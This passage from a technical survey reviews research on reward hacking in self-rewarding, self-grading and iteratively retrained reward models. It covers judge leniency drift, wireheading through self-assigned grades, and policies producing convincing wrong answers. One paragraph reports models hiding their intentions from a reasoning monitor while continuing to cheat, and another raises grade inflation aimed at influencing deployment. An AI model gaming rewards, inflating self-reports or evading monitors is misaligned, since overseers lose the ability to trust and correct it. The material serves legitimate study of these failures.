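It also made the judge more lenient. When two judgements gave different grades, the meta-judge initially chose the one with the higher grade 63% of the time, rising to 98% after one round. DPO then trained the model to write judgements like the winners, so training favored higher grades. After two rounds, the judge's average grade for responses written by the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Because the original model had not changed, the rise is direct evidence that the judge's grading had drifted.

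The judge's ranking did not clearly get worse. On 170 pairs of responses from the original model, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training, 55.1% after two rounds and 57.4% after four. The paper nevertheless lists saturation near the top grade as a limitation, because it made the judge less able to distinguish responses. The training data included judgements in the first two rounds but only pairs of responses in the last two. A lenient judge can keep ranking well for a while, but when all of a policy's responses score close to 5, the scores give it little guidance.

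*J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge alongside the policy, but requires that the judge's training labels not depend on the judge's own signals. This blocks the cycle in which a preference for high grades produces higher grades. Among other successors, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because the earlier approach did poorly on mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a reward equal to the log-probability the model assigns to its own response, but these don't extend to written grades.

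### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the intermediate steps and paid the model whatever grade it gave itself. They first prove when wireheading, or taking control of the reward signal, beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The result needs an action, available in every state, that always brings an expected reward of 1, while actions that work only through the task bring at most $r$, which is less than 1. With discount factor $\gamma$, the best achievable values are

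$$Q(\text{control})=1+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q(\text{task})\le r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same in both expressions because the agent can take control at every later step, regardless of what it does now. Subtracting them shows that taking control now has an advantage of at least $1-r$. If honest work earns at most 0.75, controlling the signal is worth at least 0.25 more, no matter how much the agent discounts future reward.

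For a model that grades itself, the controlling action is to write the top grade. But the model chooses its answer and its grade separately, so nonsense with a top grade earns as much as a good answer with one. The result therefore predicts inflated grades, but not whether the model will abandon the task. It also doesn't establish that training will find the best policy.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 500 rounds of REINFORCE on each of three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. The true score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. In the control condition, the true score was the reward and the model gave no grade. In the "Honest" condition, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward.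 In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The researchers define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

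Removing the link between grade and reward therefore cut inflation on summaries by 0.37. Some of that drop may come from better summaries, since inflation also falls when accuracy rises. The remaining 0.55 is not all overconfidence, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. The Honest condition also did not reward accurate grading, so there was little reason for poor grading to improve.

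Mistral learned to answer about 75% of arithmetic problems correctly while still inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat correct answers and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But a correct answer adds no reward once the grade is at its maximum. A more likely explanation is that Mistral at first graded right answers higher than wrong ones, so training favoured right answers until the grades reached their maximum.

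The researchers don't think this is a large problem today, because most data from self-evaluation is curated or otherwise fixed before a model trains on it. They expect it to matter more if models train continuously on their own grades without supervision. They also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

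Of the studies that reward a model based on its own grades, this one comes closest to fully testing what happens when the policy and the reward change together, since each update trained both the answer and the grade. It does not show how much each change contributed to the rise in grades. The summaries stayed poor as grades rose, which suggests that the model became a more lenient grader, but the same thing would happen if it had learned to write poor summaries that the model would have graded highly even before training. Having the trained models grade a fixed set of old summaries would have distinguished between these explanations.

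### Wrong answers that look right

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) runs the opposite test, with an old judge and new answers. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without a reference solution. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The instructions suppressed the model's reasoning before it answered, to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of wrong answers to exploit.

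To measure what the judge missed, Zhou compared every final answer with the known solution. This exact-match check was a *hidden audit*: neither the judge nor the training ever had access to it. The results on 1,319 test questions were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
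| Acceptance rate for right answers minus rate for wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The "after" figures in the top two rows are averages of three runs, and the other two rows come from the run with the mildest effect. When training rewarded exact matches instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict.

Before training, the judge already accepted most wrong answers, even though it had been instructed to solve the problem independently. It could solve 93% of these problems when it worked alone. Seeing a candidate answer evidently led it to assess whether that answer looked right instead of working out its own. Zhou calls this anchoring and describes the verdict as a score for plausibility.

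On a subset of 128 questions, the frozen original judge also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, 89% compared with 65% before. The rate also rose for judges from other model families, which the training had never changed, from 48% to 57% for Llama and from 76% to 92% for Gemma. The answers had therefore become more convincing, and exploitation explains most or all of the effect. The paper doesn't report how the trained model would judge the original answers, so it doesn't measure drift.

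This is partial collapse, in that the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, so the whole loss came from accepting more wrong answers. The last row of the table gives $J$ from Rad and colleagues' equation. Although $J$ began well above zero, wrong answers did not die out, and $J$ fell almost to zero. The training method was different, but concentrated errors would produce this pattern.

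The room for inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers accepted and $M$ the share of right answers rejected, then

$$\text{acceptance rate}-a=(1-a)F-aM\le 1-a$$

A small gap between the judge's score and the policy's true accuracy can simply mean that there are few wrong answers for the judge to accept. If the policy is 20% accurate, the judge can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 points. When the policy could reason before answering, it was about 84% accurate, so the gap could be at most 16 points. The measured gap was 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

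Training does not always reach this region. When Zhou repeated the loop with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs with no gain in accuracy, while the other two runs showed no inflation.

### Making the judge answer first

Most of the obvious repairs left the judge anchored to the answer in front of it:

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted after training |
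|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B sees the answer | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B sees the answer and is told to recompute it | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B sees the answer | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B writes its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The figures for recomputing and for writing an answer first come from the 128-question subset. Requiring all three judges to agree failed as a training reward, although it looks like the best of the weak repairs. The policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

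Having the judge write its own answer before seeing the policy's works because the judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems on its own can make the same mistake on at most 7% of them. When Zhou used this blind solver's verdict as the reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change kept wrong answers from being rewarded but did not make the model better at mathematics.

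Extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that saw the answer could write 256 tokens, while the blind solver had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048. The solver also has to be competent. In a programming test that used the program the judge rated highest out of 16, committing to a solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion.

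Longer training could bring back a different failure, convergence on a shared wrong answer, if the solver is also the model being trained. The reward is then close to the random vote, and two rounds of training are too few to rule this failure out. Zhou notes that the protection assumes the solver and policy make largely independent mistakes.

The method also needs final answers that a program can compare exactly. Two good summaries of the same article rarely match word for word, so the method can't yet be applied to summarization, the task on which Africa and Ting found the most inflation. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria before reading an open-ended response, but doesn't test this.

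## Reward models that are retrained against the policy

Besides having the model grade itself, designers can keep a reward up to date by retraining it as the policy changes, using evidence from outside the model, such as new human labels. When the reward model is frozen instead, its score almost always rises during training, while the true reward improves for a while and then often falls, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

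A flaw also becomes easier to find once the policy exploits it. In the earlier example, a check of 100 answers from the base policy had a 37% chance of missing the overrated worthless ones. For 100 answers from the policy trained with $\beta=0.1$, that chance would be below 0.1%. After training with $\beta=0.02$, a new batch would contain almost no good answers, so the reward model would need both old and new labels to learn what a good answer looks like.

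### A reward that separates the policy from an expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a policy to copy an expert from a fixed set of recordings, with no reward from the environment. The reward comes from a second network, the *discriminator* $D$, which estimates the probability that an action in a given state came from the policy and not from the expert. The method, known as GAIL, repeats four steps:

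1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the policy's behaviour and falls on the expert's.
3. Reward the policy with $-\log D$, which is high for behaviour that resembles the expert's.
4. Take one training step on the policy, with a limit on how far it can move.

Both networks train on the same expression. The discriminator's updates raise it and the policy's updates lower it:

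$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_E\log(1-D)\Big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state, and $H(\pi)$ is an entropy term that keeps the policy's actions varied. Ho and Ermon set its weight $\lambda$ to zero in all but one task. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best discriminator:

$$D=\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_\pi+\rho_E}$$

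Suppose an expert cleans the kitchen 90% of the time and the attic 10%, while the robot cleans the kitchen 30% of the time and the attic 70%. The best discriminator outputs 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 for the kitchen and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for the attic. Leaving out the entropy term, different discriminators compare as follows:

| Discriminator's output | Reward for the kitchen | Reward for the attic | Value of the expression |
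|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for everything | 4.61 | 4.61 | −4.62 |
| 0.99 for everything | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.25 for the kitchen, 0.875 for the attic | 1.39 | 0.13 | −0.98 |

The top row is the always-yes reward. It would give the policy its highest score, but the discriminator is trained to raise the expression, so its updates move it away from that row. If both networks were trained to lower the expression, nothing would prevent that collapse. The expert's recordings prevent the opposite collapse, shown in the second row, because the expression also falls when the discriminator labels the expert's behaviour as the policy's. Without the recordings, the discriminator could maximise the rest of the expression by labelling everything as the policy's.

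The reward for the kitchen falls as the robot cleans it more. When the kitchen gets 90% of the cleaning, both rooms earn 0.69. At 99%, the attic earns 2.40 and the kitchen 0.65, which pushes the robot back toward the attic. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also notes. So a constant reward can be a sign of success here, but a discriminator that has learned nothing can also produce one. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of true performance.

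Ho and Ermon had such a measure because they trained their experts on known rewards in nine simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On one of the nine tasks, supervised copying needed fewer recordings than GAIL.

### What a discriminator can miss

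Training a policy against a discriminator pushes it to remove only the differences from the expert that the discriminator can detect. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two older methods whose rewards were restricted to weighted sums of fixed features. The older methods also refitted the reward against the current policy, but on a simulated four-legged robot they produced policies consistently worse than random actions. A policy can match an expert on every fixed feature and still behave quite differently.

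A discriminator that can detect every difference between the expert and the robot may rely on one that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose the expert was recorded by day and the robot practises at night. A discriminator that relies only on brightness could output 0.01 for the expert's images and 0.99 for the robot's. The expression would then be about −0.02, higher than the −0.98 from judging which room gets cleaned, so training favours the brightness rule. The robot's reward would be about 0.01 whichever room it cleaned. If it could switch on a lamp, that would increase its reward more than cleaning the right room.

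This example is a deduction from the objective; Ho and Ermon do not report it. Their experts and learners acted in the same simulators, so there was no such difference between the recordings. Designers who use camera images would have to match the recording conditions or hide the irrelevant features from the discriminator.

Too few recordings cause a similar problem. Ho and Ermon point out that matching a finite sample exactly would stop the policy from doing anything the expert happened not to do in the recordings. A discriminator with enough capacity could memorise the recordings and reject good behaviour that they don't contain.

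The sign of the reward can also matter. Since $D$ is below 1, $-\log D$ is positive at every step, so with an uninformative discriminator the policy gets more reward by prolonging the episode, as it did with the always-yes predicate. A good discriminator would learn to detect this, so the bias is most dangerous when the discriminator lags behind the policy.

### Collecting new labels each round

Imitation needs an expert who can do the task. For many tasks, people can only judge the results, so designers instead repeat the loop that Christiano and colleagues used, refitting the reward model to new comparisons each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effects of four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

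Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, it wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a fixed model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one in place of a human. The researchers trained a new reward model of 70 million parameters on these choices, then trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps. The large model's score served as the true reward, or *gold score*.

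The first round is ordinary training on a frozen reward. Once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200, its gold score fell sharply and became negative. When the policy was restarted from the original model each round, its gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the learned and gold scores also narrowed each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still had a small amount of over-optimisation after the fourth.

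Average scores did not show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again as the policy drifted far from the original model, and they did so fastest in the first round.

Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, the reward model had about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the advantage may come from having more data. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse seen in the first round. This suggests that fresh labels also helped, although this version had four runs instead of the usual eight. Wolf and colleagues did not run the fairer test of training a single reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's responses.

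Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the newest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, combining their scores helped much more and worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

A better reward did not always repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, since a policy that has stopped varying its responses produces few differences for the new reward to score. Starting halfway back towards the earlier weights helped on average but did not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was most reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

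These results come from small models and a simulated labeller whose judgments stay consistent. Human labellers can get tired or change their minds. They can also be swayed by the policy they are judging, which would make their labels less independent of it.

### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep a handwritten reward that is mostly right and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy, and refit the correction. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because it only needs to provide a contrast that can expose whatever the current policy is exploiting.

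A preference that contradicts the reward's ranking does not determine which score is wrong. Suppose the handwritten reward gives 10 to cars that block the on-ramps and 6 to the reference policy's driving, but people prefer the reference policy. Raising its score to 11 or lowering the score for blocking to 5 would fix the ranking. But if a third way of driving is correctly scored at 8, only lowering the score for blocking would lead training to it. Raising the reference policy's score would make its mediocre driving the highest-scoring option.

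Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalise corrections to the reward for the preferred behaviour, and for both behaviours when the handwritten reward already ranked them correctly. This favours lowering rewards that are too high. The penalties fade over the rounds, so enough evidence can still override the assumption that the original reward was too high. On a set of simulated tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer preferences. As in the study by Wolf and colleagues, the preferences were simulated, here by sampling from a standard model of human choice.

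### Checkers trained alongside a language model

*Cooper* moves the cycle inside a single training run on mathematics problems. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters sees the question, the known answer and the policy's response, and scores the response. The policy trains on those scores, and the reward model then trains on one pair of responses per question. The better response is one of the policy's own that a rule-based program has accepted. An assistant model produces the worse one by rewriting the accepted response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program confirms that it fails. The loss is

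$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\text{right})-\hat r(\text{wrong})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As with comparisons between clips, the reward model gains nothing by scoring everything higher.

The program and the known answers provide the independent signal. On labelled responses, 345 of the 360 that the program accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses (63%) because it often failed to extract answers in unusual formats. Training uses the program's acceptances as evidence of correctness and uses the learned reward to score responses in formats the program can't parse.

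Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored as follows:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program alone | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during training | 42.7% |

When a Qwen model was trained against a frozen reward model, the reward score jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The frozen reward model was also given the known answers, but this did not prevent the exploitation. When the reward model was updated during training, the score stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

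On a separate benchmark, the reward model's accuracy was 89.4% at the start and stayed at about 89.7% while it was being updated. The frozen and updated versions therefore scored almost the same, although only the frozen one ruined the policy. The updates must have corrected errors on responses that the benchmark rarely includes.

Using the program alone gave nearly the same accuracy, so most of the difference from the frozen reward may come from access to good labels rather than from the updates. *Cooper* also skips a question when none of the policy's responses passes the program, because it then has no pair to train on. A policy that had already collapsed completely would therefore stop producing the data needed to correct its reward.

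*RL Tango* (2025) trains the policy and a verifier by reinforcement learning, in alternating phases. The verifier reads each solution, marks every step as correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. It is rewarded when its verdict agrees with a check of the final answer against the known one, and gets a smaller reward for following the required format. The policy's reward combines that check with the verifier's marks for the steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step is worth $1/K$ if marked correct and $-1/K$ if marked incorrect, so the policy can't raise the total just by adding steps.

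The independent signal did not prevent an early collapse. Most solutions were wrong at first, and the verifier soon learned to call every solution incorrect. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, that verdict is right 90% of the time. The hindsight predicate that rejects every goal before the agent has ever succeeded fails in the same way. *RL Tango* corrected the verifier's collapse by weighting each correct or incorrect solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions of its kind, which gives the rarer kind more weight. In the example above, the wrong solutions' share of the total weight falls from 90% to 75%.

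Compared with training on final answers alone, the method improved accuracy on five competition mathematics benchmarks by an average of 25.5% in relative terms. The comparison had no verifier, so it shows the value of adding a trained one but not how much of the gain depends on continuing to train it. The verifier's marks for individual steps are also not checked against known answers, so a policy could exploit errors in them, although the verifier set a new record on a test of finding faulty steps.

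*RL Tango* also describes PRIME, an earlier method that updates a step-by-step reward model alongside the policy, using labels for whether final answers are correct. The paper argues that PRIME's fixed numerical scores make it easier to exploit than written verdicts that vary from sample to sample. The paper's own method did better than PRIME in its tests, but the two methods differ in several ways, so this doesn't show that the variation helped.

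### Where the new information comes from

All these methods update the reward using at least some evidence that the policy's training can't change, whether expert recordings, a separate labeller's choices or known answers. In the worthless-answer example, the reward gives worthless answers 1.0 and good ones 0.8. If designers refit it to its own scores on fresh answers, it will learn the same scores again. More labels of this kind would add no information about the mistake, but a few from a competent outside judge would reverse the ranking.

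Some evidence from language models also supports this claim. Wang and colleagues' URPO method trains the policy and reward model together in one step. It often failed to develop a reliable judge when it generated all its own reward signals, and needed human preference data as well. The meta-judge that became more lenient when trained on its own comparisons is a similar case. But neither Wolf and colleagues nor *Cooper* tested the claim directly by keeping the update schedule the same and replacing the outside labels with the reward model's own.

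Even if outside evidence is what helps, designers still need a learned reward because that evidence usually covers too little. People can't compare every response a policy writes in training, a rule-based program misses over a third of correct answers, and a known final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. A learned reward extends this evidence to other cases, and fresh labels help keep it accurate where the policy is using it.

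### Can the policy and reward drift together?

Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about repeated updates. In their account, a reward model compresses complicated human aims into a simple score, and training then pushes the policy to exploit the errors that the compression leaves. When designers improve the reward, the policy adapts to the new version. They argue that the policy and the reward model often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

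The two studies cited for this claim support only part of it. Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between learned and true scores narrowed over the rounds but did not close. Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating on programming tasks. When training penalised what the monitor caught, models learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat. This is good evidence that a policy can adapt to its overseer, but it doesn't show an overseer and a policy developing a blind spot together.

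The reward model and policy could also cycle between the same errors. Suppose an untrained reward model would overrate two kinds of worthless answer, A and B. The policy exploits A until new labels correct the reward for A, then moves to B. If designers train the next reward model from scratch on only the latest answers, its training data contains many examples of B but none of A, so it can overrate A again. Keeping the old labels breaks this cycle. Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility of recurring over-optimisation, but they saw no such cycle even when they used only the latest labels. Four rounds may be too few to rule it out.

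They also explain why the process is not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable in their sense if training a policy on it, labelling that policy's outputs and refitting the reward model to those labels reproduces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a stable reward model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward changes the policy's outputs only slightly, and reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

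When optimisation is strong, a small error left by one refit can let a bad answer take over most of the output before the next batch of labels. In the formula from the worthless-answer example, training leaves the worthless answer at 1% of the output if it and the good answers all score 0.8. Raising its score to 0.9 increases that share to 60% with strong optimisation ($\beta=0.02$), but only to 2.7% with weaker optimisation ($\beta=0.1$), which does little harm before the next labels arrive. The runs that continued from an over-optimised policy show that later labels may come too late to undo the damage.
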